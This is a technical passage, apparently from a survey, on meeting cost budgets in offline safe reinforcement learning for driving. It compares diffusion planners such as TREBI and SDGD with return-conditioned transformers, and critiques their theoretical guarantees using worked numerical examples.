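Without guidance, the planner produces driving like that in its data, both good and bad. Guidance steers sampling towards plans with a desired property y, such as high reward or low cost. The two common forms of guidance come from image generation.

Classifier guidance uses a second network, which estimates from a noisy sample how probable it is that the sample has property y. The gradient of this estimate gives the small changes that would raise the probability fastest. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) adds the gradient to the mean of each cleaning step:

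$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{\tau^i} \log p_\phi(y \mid \tau^i),\ \Sigma\big).$$

The scale s sets the strength of the push. Written in terms of the predicted noise, the same idea becomes

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(\tau^i) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p_\phi(y\mid\tau^i).$$

The sign is negative because the program removes whatever counts as noise. For a quantity such as reward, a planner can use the gradient of a predicted total instead of the gradient of the log-probability. According to *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024), Diffuser trains its predictor to take a noisy trajectory and predict the return of the clean original.

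The image experiments suggest that predicted cost may be a poor guide to actual cost when guidance is weak. With the scale s = 1, the classifier gave the pictures a probability of around 50 per cent of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look like members of it. A larger scale fixed this but made the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans (2022) warn in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input until a network misjudges it. In driving, such a search could find plans whose cost the predictor underestimates.

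Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs no second network. The diffusion model receives y as an extra input, which the training program blanks out at random. The same network thus learns to predict noise both with and without knowledge of y. Sampling then uses

$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing),$$

where ∅ stands for the blank. If one entry of the prediction is 0.5 with the condition and 0.2 without it, w = 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary conditional model, and larger weights exaggerate the difference that the condition makes.

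The choice between the two also affects what a user can request later. A new predictor can steer an existing diffusion model towards a goal it was not trained for. Classifier-free guidance works only for conditions that the diffusion model has learned, so the data must contain enough examples of each budget a user might request.

### Planning by conditional generation

Diffuser and its successor, Decision Diffuser, each use one of these techniques. Diffuser follows the gradient of predicted reward. Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) presented in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, uses classifier-free guidance with returns scaled between 0 and 1, and requests a return of 1 at run time. It plans only the states, since actions such as joint torques change too abruptly to predict well, and a separate network infers the action that leads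 from each planned state to the next. It can also condition on constraints, but as categories, such as ending inside a certain circle, which a user can't raise or lower like a cost budget.

Some later safety work uses diffusion but takes no budget at run time. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to generate a new dataset for one chosen cost limit, then trains a conventional policy on it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents FISOR, which is designed for zero violations in every state and so has no budget to set.

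### TREBI's target distribution

Lin and colleagues start from the distribution p_β(τ) of trajectories in the data. They ask which distribution has the highest expected reward if every trajectory must stay within the budget and the result may not stray too far from the data. When a solution exists, it has the form

$$q^*_\kappa(\tau) = \begin{cases} p_\beta(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)}/Z & \text{if } C(\tau)\le\kappa,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

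where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and α sets the strength of the preference for reward. The formula deletes the plans that exceed the budget and shifts probability towards the more rewarding of those that remain.

Here is an invented example with three possible plans and α = 0.1.

| Plan | Reward | Cost | Share in the data | Share at κ = 5 | Share at κ = 10 | Share at κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
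| Cautious | 10 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 38% | 18% |
| Brisk | 20 | 8 | 30% | 0 | 62% | 29% |
| Reckless | 30 | 15 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 53% |

A new budget changes the shares but not p_β, so TREBI can learn p_β once and apply the budget during planning. The example also shows that the method depends on the data, because at κ = 1 no plan is left and reweighting cannot create one.

In theory, the right α depends on the budget and on how far the plans may depart from the data. Lin and colleagues found this dependence hard to work out and set α to 0.1 for every task and budget.

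### A switch between two gradients

The formula isn't directly usable for guidance, because its sharp drop to zero at the budget provides no gradient to follow. TREBI replaces the drop with a steep slope. It adjusts each plan's reward to

$$\tilde R_{\kappa,n}(\tau) = R(\tau) - n\cdot \mathbf 1[C(\tau)>\kappa]\,\big(C(\tau)-\kappa\big),$$

where the indicator **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The guide function that multiplies p_β is then proportional to exp(αR̃). The constant n is 100 or 1,000, depending on the task. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, an excess of 2 over the budget multiplies a plan's probability by e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. An excess of 0.1 multiplies it only by e⁻¹, or 0.37. So the planner practically rules out large violations but tolerates very small ones. A larger n would tolerate less, but the formula for guided sampling assumes a smooth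 guide function, and a steeper slope fits that assumption less well.

Taking the gradient of αR̃ gives a simple rule. Let z_t be the budget left at time step t. One round of planning then goes as follows:

1. The program fills a table with noise.
2. Before each cleaning step, a network estimates the plan's cost from the noisy table.
3. If the estimate is at most z_t, the program shifts the mean by Σ · α∇R, towards more reward. If it is higher, the shift is Σ · α(∇R − n∇C), which is mostly a push towards lower cost.
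4. After the cleaning step, the program overwrites the first state with the real one and returns to step 2 until the plan is clean.

TREBI generates several plans like this in each round. Among those whose estimated cost fits the remaining budget, it selects the one with the highest estimated reward and executes its first action.

The rule ignores a plan's estimated cost unless it exceeds the remaining budget. With a remaining budget of 10, the rule treats plans with estimated costs of 1 and 9.9 the same, and the reward gradient can raise the cost of both. This makes good use of the budget but leaves no margin for errors in the estimate.

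The final selection can make such errors more harmful. Suppose all the candidate plans would cost 12, and the estimates are wrong by up to 3 in either direction. Only plans whose cost the network has underestimated will pass the check. If every estimate is instead a few units too high, the planner rejects good plans and leaves budget unused.

The diffusion model generates future states as well as actions, so a plan also includes how the surroundings respond. In heavy traffic, the lowest-cost plan may depend on other drivers making room, which the real drivers may not do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that optimising over trajectories is equivalent to optimising a policy only when each action has a fixed result. When results are random, they rely on staying close to the data to limit the mismatch, which also appears in their bound on the error in expected reward.

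### Counting down the budget

TREBI replans at every time step and updates the budget each time. If the time steps are numbered from 0, the remaining budget is

$$z_t = \frac{\kappa - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k}{\gamma^t},\qquad\text{or step by step}\qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},\quad z_0=\kappa .$$

The total cost of a trajectory is c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 gives later costs less weight than they would have in a plain sum.

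With a budget of 10, γ = 0.9 and costs of 2, 0 and 3 in the first three steps, the remaining budget after the first step is (10 − 2)/0.9 ≈ 8.89. The second step costs nothing, so the budget rises to 8.89/0.9 ≈ 9.88. After the third step, it falls to (9.88 − 3)/0.9 ≈ 7.64.

| Moment | Cost just incurred | Remaining budget with γ = 0.9 | Remaining budget with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 10 |
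| After step 1 | 2 | 8.89 | 8 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 9.88 | 8 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 7.64 | 5 |

The remaining budget can grow because dividing by γ corrects for a change in the starting point. From the start of the episode, a cost of 1 at the third step counts as only 0.81. When the planner starts again from that step, the same cost counts as a full 1, so the program has to enlarge the remaining budget by the same factor.

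With γ = 1, the rule is the same subtraction that the transformers use, and z_t is the cost still allowed. With γ below 1, κ limits the discounted cost, and the undiscounted total over the episode can be much higher. For example, a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1,000, but the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is about 100. Lin and colleagues use γ = 0.99 for their walking and running robots, whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and γ = 1 for their other simulated tasks. On the robot tasks, therefore, κ does not limit the total cost per episode, which is what "budget" has meant so far.

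Unlike the transformers' cost-to-go, z_t is never fed into a network. The program only compares it with the estimated cost, so exceeding the budget does not produce an unfamiliar input. If z_t falls to −1, any sensible estimate is higher, so every denoising step pushes the plan towards lower cost. The planner can't undo the violation, but it keeps steering this way for the rest of the episode.

Plan length is a further complication, because Lin and colleagues use plans of 32 or 128 steps, while the remaining budget z_t has to last for the rest of the episode. If the estimated cost covers only the planned steps, a plan that uses up the remaining budget within 32 steps still counts as acceptable. The shortage then shows up in replanning only after the car has incurred most of the cost.

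### SDGD's budget as a condition

Chen and colleagues doubt the cost estimates that TREBI's switch depends on. On several benchmark tasks, they found that the correlation between predicted and true cumulative cost was low and unstable. With such estimates, the switch may apply the cost gradient to harmless plans and leave it off for dangerous ones.

Their target distribution has the same form as TREBI's:

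$$p^*(\tau\mid\kappa)\ \propto\ p_\beta(\tau)\cdot\mathbf 1[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\cdot\exp\big(\lambda R(\tau)\big).$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and λ has the same role as α, so the invented table above would also hold for SDGD with λ = 0.1. SDGD treats the middle factor, the indicator, differently. The indicator is flat on both sides of the limit and jumps at the limit, so Chen and colleagues argue that a gradient is unsuitable for it. They make the budget an input to the diffusion model and use the gradient only for reward.

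They write the sampling rule in terms of the score, the direction in which a small change would raise the probability of a noisy plan fastest. (It is the predicted noise with the opposite sign and a different scale.) The diffusion model learns the score s_θ(τⁱ, i, κ) for noisy versions of trajectories that cost κ or less. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of κ:

$$s_{\text{safe}} = (1+w)\,s_\theta(\tau^i,i,\kappa) - w\,s_\theta(\tau^i,i,\varnothing).$$

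Then a learned reward predictor R_φ adds its gradient:

$$s_{\text{SDGD}} = s_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,\nabla_{\tau^i} R_\phi(\tau^i).$$

The diffusion model's examples for a budget κ include all cheaper drives, so κ is a ceiling, as in Boundary-to-Region.

SDGD needs no cost predictor, but its diffusion model still has to learn from examples which plans belong to which budget, and the sampling rule includes no check of the finished plan. If few recorded trajectories fit a tight budget, conditioning on that budget may have a weak or misleading effect. Chen and colleagues also tested the reverse, with cost as the gradient and reward as the condition, and this exceeded the cost limit on every task they tried.

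The user can give SDGD a new limit at any planning step in an episode. Chen and colleagues' formal problem allows a separate limit for each stretch of an episode. Such limits differ from a budget for the whole episode, because a car that incurs a cost of 9 in each of ten separate stretches stays within a limit of 10 every time but ends with a total of 90. Enforcing a total requires lowering the limit as costs accumulate, as TREBI does with z_t.

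### How seeking reward can raise cost

Although SDGD separates the two kinds of guidance, both act on the same plan. In many datasets, high-reward trajectories also have high cost, since a faster car covers more ground and has more collisions. A reward predictor trained on such data learns to associate signs of risky driving with high reward. Its gradient then steers the plan towards higher cost, which Chen and colleagues call reward-induced cost drift.

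A little calculus shows when this happens. If a small step of size η changes the plan by η∇R, the cost changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla R\cdot\nabla C .$$

Cost therefore rises whenever the dot product of the two gradients is positive. Suppose a plan has only two adjustable features, speed and distance from other cars. An extra unit of speed raises reward by 3 and cost by 2. An extra unit of distance raises reward by 1 and lowers cost by 1. The gradients are ∇R = (3, 1) and ∇C = (2, −1), with a dot product of 6 − 1 = 5. Moving the plan by 0.1 times the reward gradient raises reward by 1 and cost by 0.5, because the added speed raises cost by 0.6 and the added distance lowers it by only 0.1.

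The budget condition steers the plan towards the budget, but a strong enough reward gradient can override it. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the budget condition, w, and of the reward gradient, λ, on MetaDrive tasks. With w = 1, increasing λ from 0.01 to 0.08 raised the reward from 0.39 to 0.51 and the normalised cost from 0.14 to 1.84, well above the limit of 1. With w = 8, the same increase raised the normalised cost only from 0.11 to 0.21, while the reward fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Whether SDGD stays within a budget therefore depends on the budget itself and on w and λ, which the engineer has to choose.

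Their remedy is a change in the reward predictor's training labels, called feasible trajectory relabelling. Let f be the number of steps that the car executes before it replans. A trajectory that incurs any cost in these first f steps receives a penalty:

$$\hat R(\tau) = R(\tau) + r_{\text{us}}\,h_f(\tau),\qquad h_f(\tau)=\mathbf 1\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{f-1}c_t>0\right],\qquad r_{\text{us}}<0 .$$

Only the opening counts because the car will certainly carry it out, whereas a later plan can still avoid costs further ahead. The penalty is large enough to put every trajectory with an early cost below every trajectory without one. This requires

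$$r_{\text{us}} < \frac{(r_{\min}-r_{\max})(1-\gamma^L)}{1-\gamma},$$

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step in the data and L is the length of the plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, a plan of 32 steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty has to be below about −27.5.

In the two-feature example, if a smoothed version of h_f has the gradient (1, −0.5) and the penalty is −2, chosen to keep the numbers small, the relabelled reward gradient is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, −0.5) = (1, 2). Its dot product with the cost gradient is 2 − 2 = 0, so a small step no longer raises cost. However, a step of size 0.1 now raises reward by 0.5 instead of 1.

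I chose these figures so that the two effects cancel exactly, which real gradients need not do.

The analysis by Chen and colleagues assumes that the direction that avoids early costs also lowers total cost on the whole. If this holds and the approximation error is small, relabelling gives a lower cost than the raw reward gradient. The result compares two ways of guiding the same planner and does not guarantee a cost below κ.

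The penalty also does not depend on the size of the budget, because κ is not an input to the reward predictor. A trajectory with a cost of 1 in its opening steps receives the same penalty whether the budget is 1 or 40. Every step the car takes comes from the opening of some plan, so the reward gradient discourages cost throughout the episode. A larger κ relaxes the condition on the diffusion model but does not reduce this penalty, so SDGD may leave much of a large budget unused. In a task where every step has some cost, such as Lin and colleagues' robot tasks, where cost equals speed, all trajectories would receive the same penalty and relabelling would have no effect on the gradient.

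### Planning speed

A transformer needs one pass through its network for each action, while a diffusion planner needs at least one for each denoising step. Guidance adds more computation. Classifier-free guidance requires one prediction with the condition and another without it, and gradient guidance requires the gradient of a predictor. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that TREBI is slower at run time than methods that do not plan.

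Chen and colleagues report that SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second and TREBI makes 1.1 on the same type of graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. SDGD is nearly twice as fast, but either planner would be slow for a car in traffic. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 6.6 metres in the roughly 0.48 seconds SDGD takes per decision, and about 12.6 metres in the roughly 0.91 seconds TREBI takes. The reported speeds are overall rates, so they do not separate the effect of the guidance method from that of other settings, such as the number of cleaning steps.

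A diffusion planner can save time by reusing its previous plan. It adds a little noise to that plan and denoises it again, which takes fewer steps than starting from pure noise. Janner and colleagues tried this with Diffuser on a simulated walking robot, and performance dropped only slightly with a tenth of the usual number of steps. Their test involved reward but no costs. A reused plan might keep a high-cost manoeuvre that the earlier remaining budget allowed, particularly if the budget has just shrunk.

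A planner can also plan less often by executing several actions from each plan. When Lin and colleagues replanned every four steps instead of every step on one running-robot dataset, reward fell slightly and violations were insignificant for most budgets. This requires a quarter as many plans, but the planner cannot respond to a collision in the first step until it has executed the other three.

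## What theory says about meeting a requested budget

A model can miss its budget because it had too little data or too small a network. To rule out both causes, researchers study an ideal model that fits unlimited data perfectly. This model meets any budget that the data cover if every action has a fixed result, but when results depend on chance, it can exceed a budget that a very simple policy would have met.

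### Perfect imitation

Let F be a request for a particular pair of totals, such as a reward of 70 and a cost of 10. Among the recorded drivers in state s, π_β(a | s) is the share who took action a. P(F | s, a) is the share of those drivers whose reward and cost from then on added up to exactly F, and P(F | s) is the same share among all drivers in s. A model trained by imitation copies the drivers who obtained F, so it should choose a as often as they did. Bayes' rule gives this frequency:

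$$\pi(a\mid s,F) = \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F\mid s,a)}{P(F\mid s)} .$$

Suppose half the drivers approaching a junction brake, and 30 per cent of those who brake end with the requested totals, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. Overall, 20 per cent of drivers end with those totals, so the ideal model brakes with probability 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75. Bai and colleagues start their analysis of CDT from this formula.

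Braking becomes more probable because drivers who brake reach the requested totals more often than drivers who don't. The calculation doesn't use expected cost, so it makes no difference whether the other 70 per cent of the braking drivers had a slightly higher cost than requested or a disastrous one.

When each action has a fixed result, this does no harm. Once the model takes an action that some matching driver took, the car ends up where that driver did. The program subtracts the reward and cost that driver received from the labels, and the model can keep following drivers whose remaining totals match them. The labels reach zero at the end, so the realised totals equal the request. In this ideal setting, one driver in a thousand matching F is enough.

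### How much chance the guarantee tolerates

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out how far this result survives a little randomness, in *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They studied models that take a return-to-go and no cost label, and found that such models need stronger assumptions than methods based on learned values. Bai and colleagues extend their theorem to a request for reward and cost together, under three conditions:

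- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the recorded drivers obtain exactly the requested reward and cost with probability at least α_F, which must be above zero.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one normal result, consisting of a next state, a reward and a cost. Anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** After each normal step, the new request equals the old one minus the reward and cost just received. This is the subtraction that the program performs at run time.

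For an episode of H steps, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_R]-J_R \le K\varepsilon\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F_C]-J_C \le K\varepsilon\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2 ,$$

where F_R and F_C are the requested reward and cost, J_R and J_C are the model's expected reward and cost, and K is a constant.

The factor H² arises because the chance that at least one step of an episode turns out abnormally is at most εH, and such a step can change the episode's total by an amount of order H. The factor 1/α_F arises because the model copies the drives that match the request. If 1 per cent of recorded drives match, and half of these match only because of an abnormal event, then half of the drives the model copies met the request by luck. This share can be larger when the requested totals are rarer.

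For reward, the inequality limits how far the model falls short of the request, which is what a user wants to know. For cost, it only guarantees that the budget gap, J_C − F_C, is not far below zero. This limits how much of the budget goes unused but not how far the model exceeds it, so a car that crashed at every step would satisfy the inequality.

The proof supports a stronger result than the theorem states. Bai and colleagues write it out for reward and call the cost case analogous. They compare the request with G, the total that the chosen actions would bring if nothing abnormal happened. Action sequences for which G differs from the request receive a total probability of at most about εH(1/α_F + 1), and the proof multiplies this by the largest possible difference. Neither step depends on whether G lies above or below the request. One line does multiply an upper bound on a probability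 by a difference that may be negative, which is not valid, but using the absolute difference repairs it. For costs of at most 1 per step, the same argument then gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[F_C]-J_C\,\big| \le K\varepsilon\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2 ,$$

which limits violations too.

Even so, the bound is too loose to certify a controller, because a useful guarantee would require other road users to be more predictable than they are. For an episode of 200 steps, with a coverage of 1 per cent and K = 1, ε has to be about 2.5 in a million to keep the violation below 10. That is one abnormal step in roughly 2,000 drives.

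Coverage is also a demanding condition. If rewards vary continuously, as speed and distance do, the probability of any exact total is usually zero, so the theorem applies only after the totals are grouped into bins. Coverage must also hold from every starting state. In a navigation task, few recordings that start from a cluttered layout may combine high reward with no cost, even if the combination is common elsewhere. Bai and colleagues note that the proof extends to more labels, such as a second type of cost. But coverage then refers to all the totals jointly, so adding a label can never raise it.

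The theorem does not apply to the infeasible requests for which CDT makes relabelled copies, because those requests have zero coverage. It also describes only plain imitation, without RCDT's learned values and cost penalty.

### A lucky short cut

A hypothetical example shows what happens when outcomes are far from deterministic. A driver can take a safe road, which always has a cost of 5, or a shortcut, which has a cost of 0 or 20 with equal probability (10 on average). Both routes earn the same reward, and half the drivers in the dataset chose each.

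Suppose a user requests a cost of 0. No driver on the safe road achieved it, but half of those on the short cut did. They make up a quarter of all drivers, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(\text{short cut}\mid 0)=\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.25}=1 .$$

Even when given the most cautious request possible, the model always takes the short cut, which is the riskier choice and incurs a cost of 10 on average.

No policy could have met a budget of 0 here, since the safe road already costs 5. A budget of 5 is different, because always taking the safe road meets it. CDT's original labels work in this case, as only the safe road has a cost of exactly 5. The ceiling reading does not. If the model learns from every drive that cost 5 or less, its training data include all the drivers on the safe road and the lucky half of those on the short cut. The short cut makes up

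$$\frac{0.25}{0.5+0.25}=\frac13$$

of these drives. The model therefore takes it a third of the time, with a mean cost of ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 10 ≈ 6.67.

| Requested budget | Short cuts if the cost must match exactly | Mean cost | Short cuts if the budget is a ceiling | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 33% | 6.67 |
| 10 | no matching drive | – | 33% | 6.67 |
| 20 | 100% | 10 | 50% | 7.5 |

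If the budget is read as a ceiling, raising it from 0 to 5 lowers the realised cost. The size of the error also depends on how often the recorded drivers took the short cut. If 90 per cent of them had chosen it, it would make up 82 per cent of the drives within a budget of 5, and the mean cost would rise to about 9.1.

Exact matching avoids the error at a budget of 5 only because no drive on the short cut happens to cost 5. If the lucky outcome cost 5 instead of 0, a third of the drives that cost exactly 5 would again take the short cut. The short cut's average cost would then be 12.5, and the model's would be 7.5.

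The problem arises because a drive's total cost depends on both the driver's decision and what happened afterwards, and the model controls only the decision. More data would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. Deleting rare trajectories, as one of CDT's safeguards does, would not help either, because lucky drives make up a quarter of the dataset.

### Labels without the luck

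Two 2022 papers on models without a cost limit propose labels that reflect only the decision. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba sort trajectories into groups and label each trajectory with its group's average return. They train the grouping so that a trajectory's group carries no information about its random events. In the example, all the short cuts would fall into one group, whatever their cost. If the labels were average costs instead of average returns, every short cut would be labelled 10 and every safe drive 5. A request for 5 would select the safe road, and a request for 0 would match no label.

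In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues give the policy a learned code as input instead of a return. A network produces the code by summarising the future of each recorded trajectory. During training, a penalty removes any information from the code about rewards and state changes that could not have been predicted from the past and the chosen action. The code can record that a driver took the short cut, but not that it went well. Another network predicts the average return for each code, and at run time the program picks a code with a high predicted return.

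Either method could handle a budget by predicting the average cost of each group or code and allowing only those within κ. This would satisfy a limit on average cost if the predictions were right, but individual drives could still exceed the limit. A budget of 10 would permit the short cut, and half of those drives would cost 20. Both methods also have to learn from data which events were due to chance. If a cautious driver and a lucky one leave similar recordings, the model may fail to tell them apart.

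RCDT includes part of this remedy. Its cost network estimates the average future cost of an action. For the short cut, that average is 10, however many lucky examples the data contain. The cost penalty therefore discourages the short cut, but the imitation term still favours it when the label is 0.

### What B2R's theorem assumes

B2R, which trains only on drives within the budget, comes with a theorem about its realised cost. Su and colleagues suppose that the model implicitly predicts a cost ĉ_t at each step, while the true cost is c_t. They assume that

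$$\mathbb{E}|c_t-\hat c_t|\le\sigma,\qquad 0<\sigma H<\delta,\qquad \sum_t \hat c_t\le \kappa-\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

Here σ is the average prediction error per step and δ is a safety margin. The theorem then states that

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le\kappa-(\delta-\sigma H),\qquad \Pr[C\le\kappa]\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right),$$

where C_max is the highest possible cost of a step.

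Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions, which place the predicted cost at least δ/2 below the budget. Adding the largest average error over H steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le\kappa-\frac{\delta}{2}+\sigma H .$$

The margin in the theorem is δ/2 larger than this, and the extra δ/2 does not follow from the assumptions. Suppose κ = 10, δ = 4 and an episode lasts 100 steps. The model predicts a cost of 0.08 per step, but the true cost is always 0.11. The error is 0.03 per step, or 3 in total, which is less than δ. The predicted total is 8, exactly κ − δ/2. All the assumptions hold, so the theorem implies an average cost of at most 9, but the true cost is 11 in every episode.

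The same case contradicts the probability bound. By the theorem, at least 34 per cent of episodes should stay within the budget when C_max = 0.11, but none do. The error is in the proof, which shows that C ≤ κ + δ/2 in the favourable case and then uses C ≤ κ instead.

For the average cost, the proof also assumes that prediction errors average to zero, a condition the theorem omits. With this condition, the average cost is at most κ − δ/2, which is within the budget, but this bound is weaker than the stated one whenever σH is less than δ/2. Without the condition, the theorem's assumptions guarantee an average cost within the budget only if σH is at most δ/2.

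A modest version of the result is therefore correct. A policy whose predicted cost is well below its budget, and whose predictions are accurate, will stay within the budget on average. It is less clear whether B2R produces such a policy. Its filter keeps every drive with a cost up to κ, but one step of the proof uses training drives that stay below κ by a margin. The model outputs actions and no explicit cost predictions, so an engineer can't check σ directly. Filtering can also make the predictions less accurate, as the short cut shows. With a budget of 5, every short cut in the filtered data has a cost of 0, and a model that learned this would underestimate the cost of taking one by 10 on average.

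Su and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the best drive with a cost of at most κ earns at least as much reward as the best drive with a cost close to κ. This holds because the first group of drives includes the second. The theorem compares the recordings available for training and does not guarantee the reward or cost of the learned policy.

### TREBI's guarantee for plans

Lin and colleagues prove when TREBI's target distribution, which contains only plans within the budget, can exist without straying too far from the data. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If d is the largest divergence allowed, the condition is

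$$P_\beta\big(C(\tau)\le\kappa\big)\ \ge\ e^{-d},$$

where the left side is the share of trajectories within the budget among those that the recorded drivers would produce.

The condition comes from the smallest change that could make the data safe, which is to delete every trajectory over the budget and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This gives a divergence of −ln P_β(C ≤ κ) from the data. In the short-cut example, three quarters of the drives have a cost of 5 or less, so d must be at least 0.29. If only 1 per cent of drives were within the budget, d would have to be at least 4.6.

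Every plan in this distribution stays within the budget, but a car that follows one may still exceed it. With a budget of 5 and equal rewards, TREBI's ideal distribution gives the safe road a probability of two thirds and the lucky short cut one third, and it excludes the unlucky short cut. But when the car follows the first action of a short-cut plan, it takes the real short cut, which goes badly half the time. One drive in six therefore has a cost of 20, four times the limit that was meant to hold for every trajectory. Once the car has taken the short cut, it is too late for replanning to prevent this.

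Lin and colleagues also give a bound on cost. With high probability, a trajectory τ drawn from the ideal distribution satisfies

$$C(\tau)\le\kappa+\sum_{t}\frac{\gamma^t K_c}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}} ,$$

where N(s, a) counts how often the dataset contains action a in state s, and K_c is a constant. The sum covers errors in the estimated cost of each step, which the analysis assumes to shrink with the square root of the count. Suppose K_c = 1, γ = 1 and the trajectory has 32 steps. If each pair of state and action appears 100 times in the data, the true cost can exceed the budget by at most 3.2. If each appears once, the figure is 32. A car's exact position and speed seldom recur, so a literal count would mostly be 0 or 1, and a count of 0 makes the bound infinite.

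This bound applies to trajectories from the planner's distribution and has no term for the difference between planned and real events. The short cut therefore satisfies it, because the planner has access to every cost and every planned trajectory has a cost of 5 or less.

For reward, Lin and colleagues do include such a term. The expected reward of the plans and of the real policy can differ by at most

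$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[(1-\gamma^{L+1})\sqrt{\frac{Ld}{2}}+\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{L}\frac{\gamma^tK_T}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}}\right],$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step, L is the maximum length of an episode and K_T is another constant. The term with the square root of Ld/2 accounts for plans that count on good luck, and it vanishes if every action has a fixed result.

In a random environment, this term is informative only for datasets that are already very safe. It equals the largest possible difference in reward multiplied by √(Ld/2), so it is smaller than that difference only if Ld is below 2. Since d is at least −ln P_β(C ≤ κ), at least 98 per cent of the drives in the dataset must be within the budget when episodes last 100 steps. The same reasoning would give a bound on real expected cost, but that bound would be at least as loose.

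### Why subtracting costs can fail

The transformers and TREBI all update the budget by subtracting the cost the car just incurred. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, argue that this update does not enforce a limit on expected cost when outcomes are random. Their method, Budget-Conditioned Reachability (BCRL), uses a different update.

V(s) is the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q(s, a) is the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in s. With a remaining budget of z, the controller may take action a only if Q(s, a) ≤ z. In the short-cut example with a budget of 5, this rule permits the safe road and forbids the short cut. Because the rule uses average costs, it does not permit an action just because some recordings of it happened to have low costs.

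Brahmanage and Kumar prove that when actions have fixed results, this rule works with the usual subtraction, z′ = (z − c)/γ, where c is the action's cost. Every policy that takes only permitted actions stays within the budget, and every deterministic policy that stays within the budget takes only permitted actions.

A made-up example shows how it fails otherwise. A car is at a junction with a budget of 10, and γ = 1. Crossing incurs no cost, but it leads with equal probability to a clear road, where the car can finish at no cost, or to a busy road, where the lowest possible cost is 20. The lowest expected cost of crossing is therefore (0 + 20)/2 = 10, so the rule permits it. The remaining budget is still 10 on either road. On the busy road, the car has no permitted action left and incurs at least 20. On the clear road, the rule lets it incur a cost of 10 to gain more reward. If it does, the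 average cost is at least (20 + 10)/2 = 15, which exceeds the budget.

The subtraction treats the two roads alike, although the car could afford to cross only because the clear road would make up for the busy one. Brahmanage and Kumar replace it with

$$z'=V(s')+\frac{z-Q(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where s′ is the state that the car has reached. At the junction, Q equals the budget of 10, so nothing is left over. The new budget is 0 on the clear road and 20 on the busy one, with an average of 10. If the user had requested 14, the new budgets would be 4 and 24.

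Writing Q(s, a) as the immediate cost plus the discounted average of V over possible next states turns the update into

$$z'=\frac{z-c}{\gamma}+V(s')-\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

This is the usual subtraction plus a correction for luck. A better next state than average reduces the budget, and a worse one increases it. The corrections cancel out on average, so

$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[z']=z .$$

The present cost plus the average future budget never exceeds the current budget. Applying this step by step, Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted to permitted actions has an expected discounted cost of at most κ. The new budget is also never lower than V(s′), so the controller always has at least one permitted action.

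The starting budget needs the same correction, which makes it κ + V(s₀) − E[V(s₀)], where s₀ is the starting state. If κ = 10 and the car is equally likely to start at either of two points, whose lowest expected costs are 2 and 6, it begins with a budget of 8 at the easier point and 12 at the harder one. The theorem requires κ to be at least the average of V over starting states, which is 4 here, and no policy could meet a lower limit.

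The guarantee can lower reward. With a budget of 7.5 in the short-cut example, a policy could meet the limit exactly by taking each route half the time. BCRL's rule excludes the short cut altogether because its expected cost is 10, so the policy would earn less than it could within the budget if the short cut had the higher reward. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their restriction can be stricter than the original limit when outcomes are random.

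The proof also assumes exact values of V and Q. A controller trained on recorded data has only estimates, and an estimate of Q that is too low can permit an action that exceeds the budget. The transformers only subtract the observed cost from the budget, so their update doesn't need these estimates. BCRL's update does use them, so errors in V and Q affect the budget itself and may build up over an episode.

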